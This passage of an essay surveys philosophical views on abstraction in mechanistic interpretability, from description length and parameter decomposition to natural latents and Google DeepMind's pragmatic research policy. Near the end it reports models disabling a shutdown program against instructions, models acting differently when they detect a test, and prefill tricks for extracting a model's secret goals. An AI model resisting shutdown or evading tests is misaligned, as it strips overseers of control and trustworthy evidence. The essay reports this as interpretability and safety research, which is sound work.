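The method took a lot of compute and needed careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and avoided the shrinkage, but still studied only small artificial networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The paper reports about 10,000 rank-one components in use. At each position in a text, the model needed 205 of them on average, or about 2 per cent.

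This description is short, but it has many errors and loses much of what the model learned. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the components that their method marked as important, its loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. With all the components switched on, the loss matched the original model's at 82 per cent of its training.

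### Networks trained to have short descriptions

Another option is to train a network that is easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed level. The size of the remaining circuit serves as the length of the description.

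The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text about equally well. Larger circuits could match the network to any desired accuracy. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues removed the circuit and kept everything else, and performance on the task fell severely. This test matters because a small circuit may be able to do the task even if the network hardly uses it.

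*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines such networks one weight at a time. The zero weights need no explanation, and the paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks.

The compact proofs compare two accounts of the same network, whereas these results compare two networks. They show that some networks have much shorter descriptions than others of similar ability, but not how to describe a dense network that already exists. For that purpose, Gao and colleagues also train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a dense network and those of a sparse one, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well.

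### Length depends on the language

The size of each of these circuits is the number of connections it has between the network's own units. If a dense network stores its variables in mixtures of units, as the two-unit network for "and" does, the same computation might be large when described in terms of units and small when described in terms of mixtures. This is a general difficulty for the view, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

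Which of two accounts is shorter can depend on the language they are written in. For hierarchical equality on 0s and 1s, one account checks whether each pair matches and then whether the two results agree. Another checks whether each pair differs and then whether the two results agree. In a language whose operations are "equals" and "not", the first takes three operations and the second takes five. In a language with only NAND gates, testing for a match takes five gates and testing for a difference takes four, so the first account needs 15 gates and the second needs 13. These two accounts hardly differ, but the order could also reverse for accounts that differ a great deal.

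Dennett anticipated a crude version of this problem. Someone could give each of his pictures a name and transmit the one with half its dots wrong by sending the letter F. He replied that a system of names has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so each name would take 900 bits. Mathematicians have a more general reply, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between them. A later paper that Martínez co-wrote bases a criterion of real patterns on a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which the program may use some other information without counting it toward its length.

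The fixed amount in the theorem matters little for large amounts of data, since it stays the same as the data grow. The theorem is less useful for choosing between two short accounts of a circuit, because the translating program may be longer than either of them. Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers have to use a substitute such as rank or the number of connections.

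Bushnaq and colleagues reply more practically by taking the language from the network. Any sum of their components is a possible setting of the network's weights, whereas methods that train a replacement network of a different design can find structure that comes from that design. I think theirs is the best available answer, but it doesn't settle what counts as simple. They describe a theoretical network in which eight separate circuits, of which only one is ever active, add up to a single rank-one matrix. Rank can't distinguish the eight together from one of them alone, so they added a penalty for components the network uses often. They say a principled, general measure of simplicity is still missing.

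Proof length has a similar weakness, because a low guarantee may mean that the prover lacked ingenuity rather than that the account is bad. The guarantee of 70.2 per cent depends on a mathematical trick that separates the average of a quantity from its variation before assuming the worst case. Without the trick, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9 per cent. Part of the gain does come from understanding the network, since the trick relies on knowing that some parts of the network vary little.

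### A short account of the wrong mechanism

Even in the ideal language, the shortest description of a network's behaviour could be false about how the network works. For example, the ordinary rule for clock arithmetic is a false description of how a network works if it uses waves instead. Dennett's pictures raise the same issue. He made a second set by a different process, which starts with blurred bars and sharpens them. The results look much like the first set, and he says it can be rational to describe both as bar codes and ignore how they arose. That is sensible for someone who only wants to predict dots, but it leaves out what happens inside, which is what someone trying to understand a network wants to know.

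Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that understanding is closely related to compression, but note that a zip file doesn't obviously give us more understanding than the original file. They distinguish an explanation that has the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. This distinction suggests a reply to the objection. The measure counts the bits needed to correct errors, and researchers can decide what counts as an error. If the account has to predict activations or the effects of interventions as well as outputs, the short rule for clock arithmetic needs many corrections. But brevity is then no longer the only criterion, since the requirement to predict interventions comes from causal abstraction.

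Compact proofs address the objection differently, because only facts about the inside of a network can shorten the proof. "It outputs the largest number" is a short and accurate description of what the 151 networks do, but a prover who knows only that must still check all 17 million inputs.

A decomposition can add up to the right weights and still reveal nothing about the network, as Bushnaq and colleagues show with an invented example. For each text in the training data, they make up a component that gives the right output on that text, and they ignore the rest of the network. A final component makes the sum equal the network's weights. Each text then needs only one component to get a perfect output, but the components are just a lookup table. Counting only the components used on each text doesn't penalise this trick, but counting the bits needed to state all the components would, because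 there is one for every text.

They address this with a causal test. The output should stay the same whether the components that are unnecessary for an input are removed completely, partly or not at all, in any combination. The lookup table fails because leaving in a few of the other made-up components ruins the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an automatic search looks for the most damaging one. The decomposition of the language model withstood a short search better than a long one. On a scale where 0 means no change, its outputs differed from the original by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320.

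Requiring complete resistance may be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which the search combines tiny effects from parts that hardly matter, and so rules out a description that most people would accept. They don't fully answer how much resistance is enough, but they suggest deciding by asking which components researchers would want to remove, and on which inputs.

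## The view that the network itself fixes the right abstraction

If a good decomposition depends on which components researchers would want to remove, the standard depends partly on their interests. Realists about abstraction want a standard that depends only on the network. They think a network has an organisation that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know about it, and that a good abstraction describes that organisation. On this view, two people who disagree about whether Alpaca checks both price limits disagree about a fact.

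### Mechanisms as things in the world

Philosophers of science developed this view for biology. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that the heart itself, with its muscles, valves and electrical signals, explains the heartbeat. A textbook chapter is good if it describes these correctly. Philosophers call this the ontic conception of explanation. On the rival epistemic conception, an explanation is whatever makes a phenomenon understandable or predictable to somebody, and it may include falsehoods if they help. The idealised claim that the 6502 processor "adds two numbers" is slightly wrong on the ontic conception, but it may be an excellent epistemic explanation for a beginner.

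Craver also proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The chip's adder meets this condition for both Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, because damaging it stops either game and starting either game activates it.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) that even an ideally complete account of a mechanism leaves out a great deal, because it has to pick out the components, causal powers and relations that produce the phenomenon. A transistor in an adder switches current, has weight and gives off heat, but only the switching helps to produce the sum. If many chips share the phenomenon, as they do with binary addition, the differences between those chips are not part of its explanation. On this view, a very abstract account can still describe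 a mechanism, and a realist need not prefer the most detailed description just because every omission leaves out something real.

The researcher still has to choose which phenomenon to explain, because every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon. Craver himself argued in 2009 that where one mechanism ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. The mechanists' realism is therefore conditional, in that the facts about the system determine which abstract account of it is right only once someone has chosen what to explain.

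### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this kind of realism to neural networks. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The argument has four steps.

1. What needs explaining about a network is how it generalises, meaning how it gives good answers on inputs that were not in its training data.
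2. The world has structure, meaning that short descriptions fit it, as they fit Dennett's bar code. Training data come from the world and share some of its structure.
3. A network generalises only to the extent that it has learned this structure or something close to it. A network that generalises well must therefore contain internal structure that accounts for its success.
4. The ideal description of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure is its "ur-explanation". A researcher's account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

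The first three steps make it likely that a successful network contains something to describe, but they don't show that it is simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb, and the ur-explanation of such a network might be little more than a long list.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need there to be only one ur-explanation, since otherwise two conflicting accounts could both be faithful. They argue for this by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data would be miraculous if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world, and that it would also be miraculous if a researcher's account predicted the activations at every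 layer and yet was badly wrong about the network.

The second use also requires that the activations be representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria for this from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to use an interchange intervention to make the network misrepresent the property.

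Some successful scientific theories have included false claims. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it. But Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an ether, which does not exist. Realists usually reply that his equations were right and have survived. This reply applies fairly well to interpretability, because an account of a network consists largely of equations.

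Neither use of the argument supports uniqueness, however. Two accounts with different variables could both predict the activations without either success being a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their premises don't rule out two such accounts, and experiments on small networks have found several accounts that pass the same tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness, a layer-by-layer match with the network's activations, also has a gap. The three-gate circuit for hierarchical equality produces only 0s and 1s, which can't be compared directly with activations. As with causal abstraction, somebody must first choose a translation, or alignment map, and decide which maps to permit. A complete record of the network's arithmetic matches perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call it the "straightforward explanation",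 say it is typically a poor one because it is long and unilluminating. Faithfulness can therefore rule out bad explanations without identifying the best of the rest. They say the best explanation also depends on what its user already understands and wants to do, so their realism is more about what a network contains than about how people should describe it.

### Four conditions on an explanation

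Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must meet four conditions.

- **Model-level.** It explains the network and not the larger product around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real things. "The ether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but there is no ether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod grew longer because metals expand when heated" only cites a law. An account of how heated atoms vibrate more and move further apart would qualify.
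- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show it to be wrong.

The first condition excludes the AI systems people now mostly use, in which a model calls tools, writes out long reasoning or works alongside other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a group of agents to a flock of birds, whose movements are hard to explain by studying one bird. A perfect account of the network might leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

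### Explanatory Optimism

Even if every network has a definite organisation, people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if the network relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms that humans understand. They propose that such concepts are rare or absent, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour.

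The idea comes from computing, where any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps a person with enough time, notes and good explanations could likewise understand any mind of the same class. Nobody has yet defined these classes of mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the explanation should be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and shouldn't depend on the number of possible inputs. They present the principle as a conjecture, give no arguments for it, and ask others to prove or refute it.

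If even the weak form is false, interpretability has a limit that better methods can't remove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers should then consider changing direction, especially those who study networks for safety. People would also have to live with machine discoveries that no human understood. Realism could still be true, because the right abstraction could exist even if nobody could follow it. But researchers would then have to choose between an accurate account that nobody could use and a usable one that is partly false.

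The problem would be smaller if networks and people tended to form the same concepts anyway.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth has argued for several years for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. One piece of evidence is that a small child can learn a word from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so the child must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word.

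Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one observer's concept must be available to another. They consider latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. A latent Λ is natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once someone knows Λ, the first observation tells them nothing more about the second.
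- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a room is at either 18 or 22 degrees, and someone takes 200 readings with a thermometer whose random errors are typically about 2 degrees. X₁ is the first hundred readings and X₂ is the second hundred. The temperature satisfies mediation, because the two batches have nothing in common apart from the temperature. It also satisfies redundancy almost perfectly, because the average of a hundred readings is typically off by only 0.2 degrees, so either batch is enough to tell whether the room is at 18 or 22.

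Other candidates fail one condition or the other. The full list of readings in the first batch satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. A constant label trivially satisfies redundancy, but it doesn't explain why both batches average about 22 on the same day.

The theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it. In the example, both batches reveal the temperature, and Bob's latent accounts for everything the batches have in common, so it must include the temperature. It may also include other things, such as who took the readings. Natural latents are also the only ones guaranteed to be determined by whichever latent Bob uses. Bob could use either batch as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable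 from each, which is the redundancy condition.

Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other. This provides the kind of uniqueness that the no-miracles argument did not, but only if Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which face came up more often in the first. With no information, the uncertainty about that result is 1 bit. Knowing the second batch reduces it to 0.058 bits on average, and the theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

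Many sets of observations have no natural latent. With one reading per batch instead of a hundred, each reading would indicate the wrong temperature about 16 per cent of the time, and redundancy would fail. The conditions also conflict if the room can be at any temperature. Someone could usually work out the temperature to the nearest degree from either batch, but the batches would still share information about the tenths. Given the temperature to the nearest hundredth, the batches would share almost no further information, but neither batch would be enough to work out the temperature that precisely. Wentworth and Lorell's examples include the temperature of a gas and the bias of a die, which also vary continuously. They argue for these informally and without figures.

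In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised Wentworth's programme in detail. They separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that these abstractions consist of information repeated in many places. They objected that the theorems then available, which dealt with this redundant information, did not show that any mind would learn it. They also wanted more experiments.

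The later paper partly addresses this with a theorem about two observers, which shows that a natural latent can be recovered from any latent that explains what the observations share. The theorem doesn't prove that a neural network will form such a latent, but Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. The natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observations share, so a system that can pass on only a little information would tend to pass on that. It can also be inferred from each observation alone, so a system that must cope with a faulty input would tend to rely on it. Their paper contains no experiments on networks.

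Even with a proof, natural latents would settle only part of the question about abstractions. They suggest which variables to look for inside a network, but not how the network computes with them. For example, two networks could both represent temperature but use it in different ways.

### Levels that predict themselves

A second proposal starts from how a system changes over time. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a coarse description of a system is self-contained, in the way a line of a program is regardless of which logic gates execute it.

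Let X be the complete state of the system as it changes over time, and let Z be a coarse description computed from X. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

however many steps of the future one considers. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The equation says that Z's own past predicts Z's future as well as the complete past of the whole system does.

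One example is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability q. If 30 molecules are on the left, the probability that the left chamber loses one is q × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. The number of molecules on the left is therefore informationally closed. Whether the left chamber is more than half full is not informationally closed, because knowing the exact number helps predict whether it will still be more than half full at the next step. With 21 molecules on the left, it may not be, but with 39 it certainly will be.

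Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure. They group the past states of X that lead to the same predictions about Z, and group the past states of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings are equivalent, so that every difference in X that matters to Z's future is already visible in Z. They prove that a description is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed. This supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes everything relevant, which is far easier to achieve for a neural network than for a brain.

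Closure doesn't single out one level. The complete description of a system is always closed, and so is a description that never changes. There may be many others between these. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk on a network whose nodes form communities. The walker's current node, its community and the size of that community are all closed descriptions, each coarser than the one before. The closed descriptions form a hierarchy. The system determines which descriptions belong to it, but someone still has to choose among them.

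Some closed descriptions are also useless. If part of a system is pure noise, a description of the noise alone is closed, because nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues compare the simplest machine that generates each description. The machine for noise has a single state, so they class it as trivial. They also count two copies of the same process as one. But a level can pass these checks and still give very little information about the system. Suppose each cell in a row becomes 1 if an odd number of the cell and its two neighbours were 1, and 0 otherwise. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even then never changes. This description is closed and not trivial, but it gives only one bit of information about a system that may have thousands.

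Closure can be applied to networks that process an input once if their layers are treated as steps in time. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the answer can be predicted as well from whether each pair matches as from all the first-layer activations. The final answer predicts itself equally well, so both the detailed account and the one that omits the comparisons satisfy closure. The paper's case studies are textbook models, including a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose weights follow a formula.

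### Do different networks converge?

If good abstractions match real structure, we might expect separately trained networks to arrive at similar ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported signs of this in 2024. They proposed that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence included comparisons between networks that process images and ones that process text.

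Two common methods for comparing such networks start by giving images to an image network and their captions to a language model. The first finds the ten images whose activations are closest to those of a given image, does the same for its caption, and counts how many of the ten neighbours match. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the images with the pattern among all the captions.

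Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can raise these scores. Measures such as CKA give scores above zero even for unrelated activations, and the scores are higher when a layer has many units relative to the number of images. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images and repeated the whole comparison many times. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled comparisons usually produced.

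Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they conclude that the trend was mostly an effect of size. For the neighbour count, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks more often placed the same items close together, though not at more similar distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close together.

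This result is already disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, so whether the overall pattern converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

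Similarities between networks may partly reflect their common design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports that untrained models are more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The similarity that remained after training was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and it was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models share a way of perceiving text but not a way of reasoning about it. This is a problem for realists who hope that networks share algorithms, because the algorithms seem to differ.

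*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what a representation is about. It calls for studying how representations function in the whole system. Similarity scores cannot show this, because they compare activations without changing them. Harding's second and third criteria require changing the activations and seeing what the network does.

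## The view that the purpose decides which abstraction is good

Realists such as Craver accept that someone must choose what to explain before the facts can determine which account is right. Pragmatists hold that the purpose of an account also determines how much it may leave out and which of its errors matter. The idea comes from philosophers of science who wanted to understand why scientists keep using models they know to be false.

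### False assumptions that stay

The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists look for causal patterns because the world is complicated and their minds are limited. These patterns are regularities, usually with exceptions, in how changing one thing would change another. One event contains many of them. Her example, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, is a can of hairspray in a hot car. The gas law relates the can's temperature to its pressure, and the greenhouse effect explains why the car got hot. Which pattern someone needs depends on their question.

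Potochnik also claims, more controversially, that a less accurate account can give better understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that never interact, and the van der Waals equation corrects for their size and the forces between them. Potochnik thinks the ideal gas law is the better explanation for some people because it shows a pattern that many gases share, which the corrections obscure. She thinks scientists shouldn't regard it as a first draft of the more accurate equation.

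Potochnik considers a false assumption acceptable if its departure from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the account and the account's purpose. For example, biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. This assumption is acceptable for showing what natural selection does, unless drift overwhelms selection, but it is never acceptable for studying drift.

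Whether an abstraction is good depends on the facts as well as the purpose. Suppose half the copies of a gene are a variant that animals pass on 1 per cent more often than the alternative. Selection raises the variant's share by about 0.25 percentage points per generation. In a population of a million, drift typically moves the share by about 0.035 points up or down, so a forecast of selection's effect can ignore it. In a population of 50, drift typically moves the share by 5 points, and a forecast that ignores it is useless.

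The network that follows the three-gate circuit except on one unusual pair of objects is a similar case. By Potochnik's standard, the original circuit is acceptable for explaining how the network usually solves the task, but not for finding the inputs on which the network fails, because the circuit is wrong about those inputs.

### Similarity in the respects that matter

Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, tries to turn this kind of judgement into a formula. The philosopher Michael Weisberg holds that a good model resembles its target in the respects that matter to the modeller. He lists features of both and divides them into attributes, such as patterns in behaviour, and the mechanisms that produce them. In the simplest version,

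similarity = shared features ÷ (shared features + features only the model has + features only the target has).

The ordinary rule "add, then subtract 12 if necessary" can serve as a model of the network that does clock arithmetic with waves. A researcher might list two attributes that they share, giving the right sums and starting again after 12. The rule also has one mechanism that the network lacks, subtracting 12, and the network has two that the rule lacks, turning numbers into waves and combining the waves. The similarity is then 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. If only attributes count, it is 1, and if only mechanisms count, it is 0. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers should therefore judge the rule very differently from someone who wants to modify the network.

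The score also depends on how the researcher divides up the features. If the two steps with waves count as one mechanism, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a related objection to similarity in general. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, which two are most alike depends on whether color or shape matters more. Weisberg accepts that similarity needs a context, and says that scientists' goals and existing practice determine which features count and how much weight each gets. A model can therefore become more or less similar to its target when only the goals have changed.

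This view is less subjective than it may sound, because the modeller's interests determine which model to use but not what that model produces. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* compares two computer models of the beech forests that once covered central Europe, which were patchy in places. In the first, each square of a grid passes through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. When an old beech falls, the sun may kill its neighbour to the north, and this is enough to turn a random arrangement into a patchy one. The second model adds tree height and storms, and in it the damage from an extreme storm remains visible for about a century. The first model can't be used to study storms, but it doesn't need them to show how sunlight can produce patches.

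Mazviita Chirimuuta defends a related view of neuroscience in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), arguing that the simplifications in models of the brain reflect the needs of investigators as well as the brain. If she is right, the success of a simple model is weak evidence that the brain is simple. The same caution applies to neural networks, where researchers look for variables along straight directions partly because those are the easiest to search for.

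### One model and three users

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions about where landmarks are and gets 100 wrong. In 98 of the wrong answers, it lacks the information and produces a guess. In the other two, its activations contain the right answer, but it has learned to give a different one.

Someone who wants to predict the model's errors mainly needs to know whether it recognises the landmark. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a signal of this kind that researchers have found in real language models. The signal indicates whether the model knows facts about the thing a question names, and changing it can make the model invent an answer or decline to give one. "The model answers correctly when it recognises the landmark and guesses otherwise" is a good account for this person, although it omits how the model stores or retrieves facts.

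A second user wants to update the model because a statue has moved to another city. The account based on recognition does not help, since the model recognises the statue both before and after the change. This user needs to know which parts of the network supply the statue's location, and which other answers depend on them, such as the name of the nearest airport. An account for this purpose can ignore every other landmark.

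A third user is looking for deception and needs to compare the model's answers with the information in its activations. An account that treats every wrong answer as a guess is right about 998 of the 1,000 answers, but it misses the two this user cares about.

A realist could point out that a complete account of the network would contain everything all three users need, but none of them could use it. The example supports the pragmatists' view that the purpose decides what to leave out and how much error to allow. It doesn't support the stronger idea that the purpose decides what is true of the network, because the account that treats errors as guesses is false about two answers no matter who uses it.

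In his review of *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Gregory Morgan worries that Potochnik comes close to the stronger idea. He objects that scientists with different aims could make incompatible claims and all correctly claim to have added to understanding. A biological trait is either an adaptation or it isn't, and treating a side effect as an adaptation misleads people. Potochnik replies that idealised accounts are a poor basis for conclusions about what the world is ultimately like. Morgan considers this a large concession.

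She also requires that the pattern be present in the thing explained, and for neural networks this requirement narrows the choice considerably. "Alpaca checks both price limits" and "Alpaca measures the distance from the midpoint" predict different results for some swaps. A researcher's purpose can make one of these accounts more convenient, but it can't change what the network does after a swap.

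### The pragmatic programme at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a research policy close to this view. Their team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it now works on specific problems that it thinks people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive safely. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full time on this kind of research.

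Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for the change. Recent models behave in ways worth studying for safety, such as acting differently when they detect a test, and reverse engineering has progressed less than the team hoped. Some networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, and most existing methods don't handle these well.

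The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also mattered. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how closely they reproduced the activations for a given number of entries. The errors got smaller, but nobody could say how small they had to be or how a given error affected the method's usefulness. The team says it learned far more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, and that the SAEs did well on some and badly on others.

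Google DeepMind therefore recommends that each project have a "North Star" (an intermediate goal that matters for safety) and a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. If the aim is to find hidden goals in future systems, a suitable proxy is to train a model to have a secret goal and ask researchers who don't know the goal to discover it. Success at a good proxy should convince people that they are closer to the real goal.

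Researchers can also use a proxy task to test their understanding. For example, they might predict the smallest change to a model's instructions that would stop it from deceiving a user, then try that change. For curiosity-driven work, the team recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a proxy task to check the findings.

The team's other rule, "method minimalism", is to try simple methods first, such as changing the model's instructions, reading its written reasoning, and steering (adding a fixed pattern to its activations). The rule allows complicated methods once the simple ones have failed.

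In one investigation, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems one at a time when it received a warning that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the computer's shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation there. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

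The explanation was good for its purpose because it showed the researchers what to change. It doesn't describe Gemini's activations, so it could not pass the layer-by-layer comparison that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to define a faithful explanation.

The team claims that the next researcher who shares its goals would probably do more good with proxy tasks than with complete reverse engineering, though it still considers reverse engineering one reasonable bet among several. This doesn't commit the team to pragmatism in philosophy, and it doesn't claim that the facts about a network depend on anyone's interests. The team thinks networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, together with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. A realist could accept the whole policy, and someone who agreed with Potochnik could reject it, because her view doesn't determine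 which purposes deserve the most work.

### When the proxy and the goal come apart

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people try to maximise it. Google DeepMind applies this to its own method. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a test but fail against real deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own results and change the proxy when it no longer tracks the goal.

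Knowing when that has happened is difficult. The team says researchers can rarely study the goal directly, because it concerns future models. Researchers can compare several proxies, but these may all fail in the same way.

A reader of the post suggested building the expected difference into the test. Researchers sometimes get secrets out of a model by starting its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting it continue. This trick will probably work less well on more capable models that expect it, so one could teach a current model about the trick and see whether it still works. Someone replied under the post that tests like this are acceptable for narrow questions, but doubted that open-ended study of an artificially modified model would teach much about real ones. Such tests can show that a proxy will fail in a way someone has thought of, but they can't rule out other failures.

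*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that relying on practical scores can also reduce understanding. Research on a network's internals takes extra work, and under the pragmatic policy it must compete with simpler methods that don't. The projects that continue will be those that outperform the simpler methods, whether or not they explain how the network works. The post's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers warn that it could describe structure that isn't there, so it might improve a safety score while giving people a false picture of the model.

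Google DeepMind could reply that a proxy task can be to predict what a model will do, which rewards understanding directly. This answers part of the objection. A project would still have to predict something that somebody considers relevant to safety, and the team expects most insights into today's models to matter mainly as evidence about which methods work.

### Understanding that outlasts today's models

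Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, replied to the DeepMind team within days. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. His first reason is that understanding helps when several explanations fit the same behaviour. He compares this understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program. Without one, programmers print a few values at a time and guess the rest, and a debugger often reveals that some of their assumptions were false.

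Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If researchers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to know which changes would break it. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the problem goes away doesn't know when it will return.

Google DeepMind argues in reply to this kind of worry that a radically different AGI would undermine almost all experimental safety research, including much of what interpretability researchers already do. The team expects the first really dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if they arrive soon, and thinks that studying the most advanced models available will help researchers adapt to later changes. The disagreement is therefore partly about forecasts. Gao's argument is stronger, and the team's weaker, if a major change in design is likely or AGI is a long way off.

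Gao admits that he has no watertight definition of "full understanding", but he thinks researchers can measure progress without one. They can replace activations with values predicted from a written explanation and see whether the network still performs well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised, so researchers use weaker measures and try to move to stricter ones.

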